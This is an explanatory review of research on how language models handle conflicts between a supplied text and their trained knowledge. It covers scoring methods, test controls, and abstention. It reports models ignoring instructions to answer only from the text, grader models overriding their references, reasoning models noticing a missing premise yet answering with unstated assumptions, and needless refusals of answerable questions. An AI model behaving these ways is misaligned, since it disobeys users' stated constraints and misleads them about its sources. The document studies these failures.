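### Counting the answers

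Longpre and colleagues summarise tests with altered passages in a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + passage answers)

They include only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. The table illustrates the ratio with invented results for 100 such questions.

| | Passage answer | Remembered answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
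|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70 | 20 | 10 | 20/90 = 0.22 |
| Stricter prompt | 45 | 5 | 50 abstentions | 5/50 = 0.10 |

The stricter prompt more than halves the ratio, but the model also gives the passage's answer to fewer questions, 45 instead of 70. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff when they compared two ways of training a small model. One method reduced the share of remembered answers from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on the altered papers also fell, from 39.2% to 38.5%.

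The "neither" group can contain leaks too. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so they counted "the astros" as neither when the model's remembered answer was "the Houston Astros". In one part of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 25.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies matched neither answer. The author repeated the analysis, counting these replies first as remembered answers and then as passage answers, and the main pattern for that model held both times.

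Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together, as shares of all the questions. A context-only test would therefore report leaks, abstentions and answers that follow the passage separately, plus a count of anything else.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, point out that the memorisation ratio gives one figure for a whole model and covers only cases of conflict. Their alternative, the persuasion score, measures how far a particular context changes the probabilities of all possible answers:

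persuasion score = Σ P(answer | context, question) × log [P(answer | context, question) / P(answer | question)]

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. Without a context, it gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1. After reading that London is the capital, it gives Paris 0.2 and London 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. A score of zero means the context didn't change the probabilities. The score detects changes too small to alter the final answer, but a high score doesn't rule out the use of outside knowledge, because the model in this example would still answer Paris one time in five.

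### Controls for a sound test

A closed-book check shows what the model can answer without the context. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), models answered 16% to 36% of questions about Mexican regulations correctly without the evidence and 97% to 100% with it. Memory therefore can't explain most of the correct answers, though it may have contributed to some. One closed-book question can't establish what a model believes, because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze count an answer as a belief only if the model gives it for several wordings of the question and also rejects the alternative.

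The test also needs a baseline with the unaltered passage. If a model can't answer from the original, researchers can learn little about memory from its failure on the altered version. Xu and colleagues add two more comparisons, a paraphrase that keeps the answer and a version with irrelevant paragraphs, to check whether editing or lengthening the text is enough to cause errors.

Canedo's retraction shows why every condition should use the same prompt unless the researcher is testing the prompt itself. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two instructions on the same questions and false sentences, one to use only the document and one to use the model's own knowledge. But the second prompt also warns that the document "may contain errors", so the comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the choice of source.

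Researchers should try several wordings and layouts. Zhang found that changing only the layout of the scene data raised one model's leak from 0 to 62 percentage points. The order of documents also matters. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave models two conflicting documents and then swapped their order to separate a preference for one document from a preference for its position.

The altered facts should be plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* included a false sentence in which an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of Rand Paul, a living American politician. A model that rejects this sentence is still using outside knowledge, but that may not predict how it would treat a revised price list. Wang and colleagues avoid absurd alterations by using values that are true of something similar, such as a state's minimum wage in a different year.

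Finally, the grader must not rely on its own outside knowledge. Many researchers use a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer and told the grader to mark by it anyway. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The graders often rejected answers that matched the new reference, so a model that correctly followed an altered passage could be marked wrong. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

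Sun and colleagues had the same problem and switched to multiple-choice questions for most of their tasks. This removes the need for a model grader, but listing the remembered answer as an option may remind the model of it. Xu and colleagues instead let the model write its own answer and used a program to compare it with a fixed list of accepted forms. Zhang also used fixed rules, which agreed with human labels on whether the character had used the hidden fact in 773 of 782 replies.

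## When the text contradicts what the model knows

Early tests with altered passages suggested that models often ignore a text that contradicts what they have learned. Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older Google language model, to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in each test passage with another of the same type. In one passage, they replaced Saint Peter, the guardian of the gates of heaven, with the designer Mary Quant. Versions trained on a dataset called Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. Versions trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer in up to 75%.

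T5 gave the old answer most often on questions it had seen in this training, or on similar ones. The memorisation ratio also rose with model size, across models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But T5 had learned from examples how to use a passage, and nobody had told it to ignore outside knowledge, so these results don't show that it failed to follow an instruction.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) extended the test to models that read many passages at once. Memorisation remained at between 2% and 15% even when the researchers altered every passage. When they altered only some, the models tended to give the original answer.

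Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, blamed models' failure to follow contradictory text on the name swaps used to create it. For example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" can produce the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". They gave ChatGPT that sentence and told it to answer from the text, but it still gave Washington D.C. as the capital.

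Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write passages supporting false answers. In one, a place called Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, the French government's website lists it as the capital, and the royal palace is there. Given such passages, the models usually adopted the false answer, about 96% of the time according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. When Xie and colleagues added a second passage supporting the answer the models remembered, the models tended to return to it.

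The same models read both kinds of passage, so differences between models can't explain the change. But the passages differed in more than coherence. The one about Néma also repeats the false answer and gives reasons for it, and either the repetition or the reasons could have made the models more likely to accept it.

Even when a passage is fluent, though, models don't always follow it. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write several paragraphs supporting a false answer to each of about 1,000 school science questions. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage says that wood is magnetic and that early shipbuilders used magnetised wood. The researchers told models to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

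GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly from memory, but it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. Some of the questions are awkward because the passage has to do more than state a false fact. If it says wood floats because it is magnetic, it also has to explain how magnetism makes wood float. Most passages probably gave such explanations, since people reached 95% on a sample.

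In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou varied how wrong the document was. They changed drug doses, sports records and other figures to values ranging from a tenth of the true one to ten times it. They also changed names, from slight alterations (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to comical ones (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface). When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models followed the document less often when its answer was further from the truth and when they had given their own answer a higher probability.

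### The same facts in five tasks

These studies used different facts, models and prompts, so their results are hard to compare. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them.

They started with questions that have at least two answers supported by real sources. For each model, they kept only the questions that passed the belief check described earlier. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, so the models answered different sets of questions.

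One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. Suppose a model believes the answer is fishing. An agreeing passage describes many residents working in fishing, while a plausible contradiction describes many working in fields like IT, medicine and engineering. GPT-4o produced the implausible contradictions by rewriting the passages to clash with real-world knowledge or logic. In one example, a dance party of tiny alien creatures caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

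With the plausible contradiction about Kodimunai, the five tasks have these correct answers:

| Task | What the model has to do | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and medicine |
| Context only | Answer from the passage alone | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Combined | Use both the passage and its own knowledge | Both answers |
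| Two passages | Use an agreeing and a contradicting passage | Both answers |

In every task except copying, the model chose from four options after writing an explanation. The context-only prompt told it to answer strictly from the context, without external knowledge or assumptions "beyond what is explicitly stated". The open models' accuracy on this task was:

| Model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
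|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% |

Every model did best when the passage agreed with what it already knew. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on agreeing ones. Qwen2.5-14B lost more, about 46 points, although Sun and colleagues call GPT-5.2's drop the largest. OLMo2-13B was close to guessing even on agreeing passages, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of conflict.

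The contradicting passages don't seem to have been harder to read. On the copying task, Qwen2.5-14B's word-overlap score was 78 out of 100 on agreeing passages, 80 on plausible contradictions and 81 on implausible ones. The model could find the sentence it needed but often failed to choose the matching answer.

Still, the drops don't measure how often the models relied on memory after being told to ignore it. Sun and colleagues don't report which wrong options the models chose in the context-only task, so some errors may have had other causes. When a passage agrees with what a model remembers, memory can also help it choose the right answer, and part of the drop is the loss of that help.

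In the Kodimunai question, for example, neither passage states which occupation is the most common, only that many residents work in certain fields. A model that followed the prompt literally would answer that the passage doesn't settle the question, but that isn't one of the four options. A model that believes the answer is fishing can use that belief to answer correctly when the passage mentions fishing, but not when it mentions IT.

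### Ignoring the passage instead

In the memory-only task, the prompt instead told models to ignore everything they had been given and answer from their own belief. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. It was much worse at ignoring plausible false passages than implausible ones, and all five open models showed the same pattern.

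A more charitable explanation is that GPT-5.2 might have treated the plausible passages as evidence because they came from real sources, and changed its answer as a person might after reading an encyclopedia. But the prompt had told it to ignore the passages, and a user who wanted the answer the model would give without them would have received the wrong one.

Plausibility had a less consistent effect in the context-only task. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B did better with implausible contradictions than with plausible ones, while the other three open models did better with plausible ones. A believable passage is harder for a model to ignore, but the model won't necessarily follow it when told to.

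Sun and colleagues also added text explaining why the contradicting answer was right. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised accuracy on the context-only task from 70.2% to 85.5%, but lowered it on the memory-only task from 25.7% to 4.1%. Models also relied more on the original passage when it was repeated to about the length of the version with the explanation. So repetition alone may account for part of the effect that Xie and colleagues attributed to coherence.

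Repeating the contradicting passage also changed the errors models made in the two-passage task, where they should have reported both answers. Averaged across models, the share of errors in which they gave only the remembered answer fell from 37% to 15%, while the share in which they gave only the contradicting answer rose from 23% to 48%.

Grading against a reference answer is also a context-only task, and GPT-4o sometimes relied on its own knowledge when doing it. In one example, the question is whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer is yes. The altered passage recommends sandpaper, chewing gum and motor oil, and the tested model repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the grading instructions told it not to use world knowledge.

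Sun and colleagues measured how well graders agreed on 50 answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.90 between two people but 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people. The sample is too small to measure the bias in GPT-4o's grading precisely.

### Comparing instructions

Wu and colleagues tested each of their three instructions (context only, context first and memory first) with passages that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. Under their strictest measure, a model passed a question only if it answered correctly in all nine combinations, and no model passed more than half the questions.

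The pass rate makes the models look worse than they are, because a question counts as passed only if the model is right in every combination. A model that was right 90% of the time in each combination, with independent errors, would pass only 39% of the questions. Still, the result shows that the models handled few questions correctly in every combination, and that a good score under one instruction can hide failures under another. Larger models passed more questions than smaller ones from the same family, by up to about 38 points.

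*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 paper by an independent researcher, tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to the paper, they had mixed up three situations, in each of which a different factor matters most:

- When a model sees only a document, the quality of the document matters most.
- When its remembered answer is also in play, for example because it has already given that answer, what matters most is how well it knows the fact.
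- When the task specifies a source, that instruction matters most.

In one test, five models received 450 questions about films, books and people, each paired with one false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". With no instruction about sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

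When GPT-5.5 had answered first, it accepted false sentences about obscure subjects much more often than those about popular ones (94.6% versus 71.0%). It followed the false sentence more often still, 98.2% of the time, when the prompt only reminded it of its earlier answer and did not include the earlier turn.

The author then changed the instruction on 100 of these questions. Told to answer "ONLY" from the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time, and at least 91% of the time for obscure and popular subjects alike. Told to use their own knowledge, and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed it at very different rates:

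| Model | Followed the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

The context-only result is good news for users with simple questions, but the test was easy because most of the models already followed the false sentence nearly every time without the instruction. That left little room for improvement. The clearest exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which followed only 72% of false sentences about popular subjects by default.

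The framework explains some of the disagreement between studies. It fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models are less likely to follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training when a second passage supports it. However, the paper credits one of Xie and colleagues' findings to a different group, so one of the four contradictions it tries to resolve isn't between two studies. Its experiments also didn't compare coherent and incoherent passages, so its account of document quality rests on earlier work.

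GPT-5.2 lost 31 points on a context-only task, while GPT-5.5 almost always obeyed a similar instruction. The models were different, but so were the tests. The false sentence about Supercock gives an answer that the model can copy. Sun and colleagues used passages that the model had to interpret, some of them absurd, and listed the remembered answer among the options. Listing that answer is unlikely to fully explain the drop, because Xie and colleagues did the same and their models usually followed the passage. Minder and colleagues found that models obey more reliably when the context states the answer explicitly.

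### Whether models misread the instruction

These failures may simply occur because the prompt doesn't make clear which source to use. If so, a clearer prompt should prevent them.

That can't be the whole explanation for newer models. GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence almost every time under one instruction but only 6% of the time under another, so the instruction clearly affected its answers. GPT-5.2's results on the memory-only task are also evidence against a simple misreading. If it had taken the prompt as a request to answer from the passage, it should have followed absurd passages as often as believable ones, but it answered correctly 71.8% of the time with absurd passages and 33.7% with believable ones.

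Sun and colleagues tested the explanation with three strengths of instruction. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral one "Answer the question based only on", and the strong one "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Moving from the neutral to the strong version raised Mistral-7B's average score across all tasks slightly, from 46.5 to 49.5, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8.

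The researchers conclude that the pattern of results stayed the same at every instruction strength, but their detailed figures for Mistral-7B don't support this for the context-only task. Under the strong wording, the model scored 46.4% with agreeing passages and about 54% with either kind of contradiction, the reverse of the main experiment. The check also covered only these two small models, so it can't show whether a stronger instruction would have helped GPT-5.2.

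In another check, they kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with an agreeing passage. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 71.4% with plausible contradictions and 61.6% with implausible ones on the context-only task. Its errors are less likely to come from misunderstanding the questions or the answer format, since it had already answered the same questions correctly. But it may still have misunderstood the instruction, because a model can ignore the instruction and still be right when the passage agrees. Some of the original correct answers were also probably lucky guesses, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat on any second test.

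Misreading may therefore explain some failures, especially in small models. In stronger models, the instruction has a large effect, but so does the content of the passage, and a user can't remove the content's effect just by making the prompt clearer.

### When resisting a false text is a fault

Ming and colleagues count a model as wrong if it answers that branches float because wood is buoyant, since the passage supports a different answer. Wu, Wu and Zou would count the same behaviour as right, because they want models to reject false documents. Which score is appropriate depends on what the user asked for.

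A model that hasn't been told to use only the context is often right to resist a false document. Most people who ask about the maximum dose of a drug want the real maximum, even if a search has turned up a page with ten times that figure. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a web page that repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that follows the page misleads the user.

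Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the supplied text but override it where it conflicted with established facts. On 2,250 questions with altered passages, this instruction raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%, measured against real-world facts. The gain came mainly from passages with swapped names or logical contradictions. Accuracy barely changed on passages with altered dates or added distracting evidence.

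But a model can only correct errors that it recognises. Gemini answered only 44.7% of these questions correctly without a passage. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 47% of questions correctly from memory and 94% with a correct document. Telling it to trust its memory over every document would usually lead to worse answers, especially about recent news, where its accuracy from memory was only 9%.

When a model is told to use only the text it is given, a factually correct answer can be an error. Suppose a pharmacist checking a draft leaflet for misprints asks a model to state the maximum dose using only the leaflet. If the leaflet gives ten times the real dose but the model answers with the real one, the pharmacist will think the leaflet is correct and miss the misprint.

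Critics of strict obedience can object that someone might act on a dangerous figure if the model repeats it without comment. That is a good reason to add a warning, but not to replace the figure silently. The model could report the dose in the leaflet and then add separately that it looks ten times too high. This remark uses outside knowledge, so a very strict instruction would rule it out, but the reader can see which part of the reply came from the leaflet.

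Users can choose how much judgment the model applies. Wu, Wu and Zou compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to follow the document literally, with a loose one, which encouraged it to make a reasonable judgment. GPT-4 followed the document more often under the strict prompt. Under the loose one, it followed the document much less often when it was confident in its own answer. This is sensible if the user wants the truth, but a failure if the user wants to know what the document contains.

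## When the text does not contain the answer

A model that follows a leaflet with the wrong dose can copy that dose. If the leaflet gives no dose, the model has to reply that the leaflet doesn't give one, even if it learned the right dose in training.

A model's use of outside knowledge is harder to spot when the text does not contain the answer. If the model answers "Paris" where the text has London, it plainly contradicts the text. But a true fact that fills a gap in the text looks fine until someone checks the document, and people often ask a model so that they don't have to check.

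### Facts that a text mentions but doesn't assert

A text can contain the words of an answer without answering the question. Basmov and colleagues used this to look for leaks in models from 2023. They took 50 simple statements and rewrote them so that each fact was denied or only possible. They did this for true statements, for false ones and for statements about invented things. One of their examples uses bigos, a Polish stew:

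| | True content | Invented subject | False content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Bigos is a stew. | Zorg is a stew. | Bigos is a cake. |
| Denied | Bigos is not a stew. | Zorg is not a stew. | Bigos is not a cake. |
| Possible | Bigos could have been a stew. | Zorg could have been a stew. | Bigos could have been a cake. |

Only the text in the top row answers the question "What is bigos?" (or "What is Zorg?"). In the other two rows, the correct reply is "None". A model that used only the text would reply "None" equally often in every column of a row, so a difference between columns suggests that stored knowledge affected the reply.

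The models often missed words like "could have been" and answered as if the text had stated the fact. For most models, this error was most common when the content was true and least common when it was false. They got more questions right with false content, but this seemed to be because the content conflicted with what they had learned, which made them abstain whether or not the text answered the question.

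Some replies clearly drew on outside knowledge. Given "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", a model answered that the currency is the euro, which the text never mentions. Answers like this made up 22% of the errors on false content.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the models to answer "None" when the text didn't answer the question, but didn't tell them to ignore what they already knew. When the researchers added that instruction, scores rose and the gaps between columns shrank somewhat but didn't close. The models are too old for their scores to be much evidence about current ones.

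### True passages about the wrong year or place

People who search a large set of documents often get an accurate passage about something slightly different from what they wanted. Wang and colleagues wrote 959 multiple-choice questions to test how models handle such passages. One question is about Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The right passage gives that figure, and the wrong-year passage correctly gives the wage on 1 January 1998, which was $5.15. Other questions come with a passage about the wrong place or a different thing with the same name. The last answer option is always "Insufficient information".

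They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, first with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention how to use the passage. They then told the models to use only evidence about the exact subject and time in the question, not to correct it with outside knowledge, and to abstain if it wasn't enough. On average, the models chose:

| | Mismatched passage, ordinary prompt | Mismatched passage, context-only prompt | Right passage, ordinary prompt | Right passage, context-only prompt |
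|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 56.8% | 7.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Answer for the wrong year, place or thing | 29.3% | 15.1% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Insufficient information | 12.2% | 77.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Another wrong option | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

The figures for mismatched passages include only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, so it could have answered them from memory.

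The models were instructed to abstain when the passage didn't match the question, so the rise in abstention from 12.2% to 77.9% and the fall in true answers from 56.8% to 7.0% both came from following the instruction. Judged only on real-world accuracy, the models would seem to have done much worse.

The remaining 7.0% of answers are probably leaks of outside knowledge. If the models had been guessing, they would have chosen the other two wrong options about as often as the true one, but they chose those only 0.1% of the time. In the 15.1% of answers that gave the wrong year's figure, the models made a different mistake by applying a figure from the passage to a question it didn't answer.

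Most of these mistakes came from OLMo-2-13B, which chose the mismatched answer 62.6% of the time under the context-only prompt. The other five models averaged about 5.5%.

With the right passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, even though the models could have followed the instruction without losing accuracy. Most of the drop came from models choosing wrong options. They abstained on only 0.8% of these questions, so excessive caution doesn't explain it. Accuracy fell to about 78% for Qwen3-8B and 81% for Qwen3-14B, but stayed at about 99% for Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B. Wang and colleagues changed several parts of the prompt at once, so they can't tell which one caused the errors.

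The models also did badly in the one case where the instruction required them to detect a contradiction. When given both the correct passage and a false one about the same year, they should have abstained, but on average they did so only 44.5% of the time. Gemma-3-12B abstained on 99.4% of these questions and Qwen3-32B on 7.2%, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

Part of the difficulty is recognizing when a passage doesn't apply to the question. When Wang and colleagues tested this separately with mismatched passages, the models correctly answered that the passage didn't apply only 62.4% of the time. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still chose the mismatched answer for 20.3% of the questions where they had correctly identified the mismatch. All of these answers were single letters with no chain of thought, so reasoning models might do better.

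### Prompts with no relevant facts

Models seem to follow the instruction to ignore outside knowledge much better when the prompt contains nothing that resembles an answer. In Canedo's test, described earlier, where models had no facts to work from, a strict prompt cut their score from 0.299 to 0.035. A second wording of the strict prompt cut it to 0.019.

Canedo also gave the models 50 facts taken from a different question, which is a less unusual case than an empty prompt. Under the strict prompt, they scored 0.579 with the right facts and 0.005 with the unrelated ones. Under a prompt that allowed outside knowledge, they scored 0.231 with the unrelated facts. Nearly all of that came from questions they could answer from memory, where they scored 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest. The strict prompt therefore seems to have stopped the models from giving many answers they could still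 recall.

These scores can't show whether the models failed by refusing or by answering wrongly, because both score close to zero. The two prompts also use different answer formats, so the exact difference between their scores is unreliable.

The comparison that Canedo retracted shows how much mismatched prompts can distort a result. On questions that needed four linked facts, supplying the facts seemed to lower the score by 0.338. When models with and without the facts got the same strict prompt, supplying the facts raised the score by 0.147, but there were only 12 such questions, so the gain could be due to chance.

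Small models can also follow an instruction to abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions with five retrieved passages. When none of the passages contained the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the time.

That rule about abstaining mattered for one model, Phi-4-mini. It answered 26.7% of questions from one dataset when its only instruction was to use the context, and 1.0% when the prompt also included the rule. But without any passages, the models answered only 12% of the questions correctly, so the low answer rates are weaker evidence than they seem that the models withhold answers they know.

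The failure named in the paper's title happened when one of the five passages contained a planted wrong answer. Under the same abstention rule, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, usually with the planted name. Only abstention counted as correct, but a model that repeats the planted name is following its text, so the 41.6% doesn't measure how often models disobey an instruction to use only the given text.

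### Puzzles with a missing clue

Stronger models did much worse on a test where most of the needed text remained. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. Everything a solver needs is in the puzzle, so deleting an example can make a question impossible to answer.

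To find the examples that matter, the researchers gave each one a Question Damage Score:

score of an example = number of questions that need a word found in no other example

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. The researchers made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example and another without a randomly chosen one. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to solve every question "strictly and entirely" from the puzzle and to write "N/A" if they couldn't.

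The models rarely abstained. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 did so on 2, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the model had also abstained before the deletion, the counts fall to 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between the random and the targeted deletions.

A puzzle in Pali, an ancient Indian language, shows how hard it is to interpret a correct answer that the text does not contain. Only one example contains *hoti*, which means "is". In one question, the solver must translate a sentence ending in *hoti* into English. The solver can still translate the other words as "king", "of the village" and "god", and guess that *hoti* means "is". In another question, the solver must translate "The meaning of the world is god" into Pali, and can reuse *hoti* after guessing its meaning.

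Gemini answered seven of the eight questions on this puzzle correctly (a score of 0.88) both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of these two correctly without the example. But a good solver could do the same by guessing from the wording of the questions. In other languages, a solver may be able to rebuild a deleted word from parts that appear in other examples, which the score doesn't reflect because it counts whole words.

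The abstention counts are also less clear than they look because the researchers report them by puzzle, while a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. The counts may omit a model that wrote "N/A" for one question and answered the other seven.

The best evidence that the models used outside knowledge comes from a simpler test in the same paper, which removed every example. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.173, Claude 0.151 and Gemini 0.270, most likely from knowledge of the languages or of the published puzzles. GPT-5.4 abstained on only 10 of the 53 puzzles, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none.

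### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model may answer because it hasn't noticed that anything is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, looked for both in mathematics problems missing a necessary condition. In one problem, James runs three sprints three times a week, and the solver has to work out how far he runs without being given the length of a sprint.

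GPT-4o checked each step in the chains of thought of four open reasoning models for doubt that the problem could be solved. On these school-level problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its chains but abstained in only 16.5% of its answers. s1.1-32B expressed doubt in all of its chains and abstained in 16.0% of its answers. The doubt usually appeared within the first few steps, after which the models went back over the problem, tried out assumptions and often gave an answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 3,200 tokens on average for a problem with a missing condition and 1,200 for a complete one.

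A model can express doubt, for example by writing "wait, is that right?", without having found the gap. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a stricter check than looking for doubt. A second model reads the question and the chain of thought but not the final answer, and it counts only chains that explicitly identify what is missing or inconsistent. The second model is told that "recognition can precede a guess". *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) also describes models that identify a missing premise, replace it with an unsupported assumption and then give a definite answer.

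The mathematics problems don't measure leaks directly. The prompts didn't forbid outside knowledge, and how far James runs isn't a fact about the world that a model could be expected to know. But they do help to explain why obedience varies so much between studies, because Fan and colleagues also varied how easy the gap was to see. In their easiest set, they attached a question to the wrong story, so that a problem about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils "she" has. The hardest set removed a condition from competition problems. The models abstained at these rates:

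| | Question from another story | School problem with a missing condition | Competition problem with a missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

All three models abstained far less often when they had to do some of the mathematics to discover that a condition was missing. This fits the contrast between Canedo's unrelated facts and the linguistic puzzles, where a solver has to work out most of the grammar before they can see that a word is missing.

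The obviousness of the gap can't be the whole explanation, though. When Majmudar and Filatova removed every example from their puzzles, the gap could not have been more obvious, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still tried to solve 49 of the 53. The same model was one of the six that mostly withheld their answers in Canedo's study. Canedo's prompt stated that no facts were available, while the puzzle prompt called the model "an expert linguist and puzzle solver" and didn't mention the missing examples. That wording may have encouraged the model to try. The two studies also used different questions and scoring, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

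### The cost of abstaining too often

A stricter instruction usually reduces leaks of outside knowledge, but it also makes the model withhold some answers that the text contains. Wu and colleagues found many of these needless "I don't know" answers in open models from 2024.

In the small-model study, adding the abstention rule cut the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3% when all five passages supported the answer, but 54% of the withheld answers had been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient made them more cautious with good passages and only slightly better at rejecting misleading ones.

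A much stricter method compared each answer with the one the model gave without any passages, and made the model abstain if the two differed. This cut the answer rate on questions with a planted falsehood from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the correct answers the models had given from good passages. The method is also wrong in principle for a context-only task, because it rejects answers based on the text when they differ from the model's stored knowledge.

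Whether a stricter prompt is worth it depends on how often the text fails to answer. In the results of Wang and colleagues, the context-only prompt raised the rate of correct behaviour by 65.7 points when the passage didn't match the question, and lowered it by 7.4 points when it did. If *s* is the share of questions that the text doesn't answer, and every error costs the same, the prompt helps when:

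65.7 × *s* > 7.4 × (1 − *s*)

This is true when *s* is more than about 10%. The figure is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and because errors are rarely equally harmful. A lawyer would probably accept many needless refusals to avoid one invented clause. Someone searching a staff handbook for the holiday policy might soon stop using a model that kept refusing.

Current models also differ widely in their baseline caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Some of those abstentions may have been reasonable, if the model didn't know the answer.

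When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, every model abstained more often, but the increases were modest and only two were statistically clear. A model that abstains often may therefore be poor at telling when the answer is missing.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to respond to a missing premise by asking for it, giving an answer that depends on it, or abstaining. For the problem about James, a model could reply that he runs 540 metres a week if each sprint is 60 metres. The user can then see the assumption and replace it, which isn't possible when the model fills in a number without saying so.

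## Judging what follows when the conclusion is hard to believe

A logic exercise usually states every premise needed to judge whether the conclusion follows, so the model needs no outside knowledge. But what the model learned in training can still interfere with its judgment if the conclusion matches or contradicts that knowledge.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not anyone would believe it. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested people on valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. They used syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, much like these:

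| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

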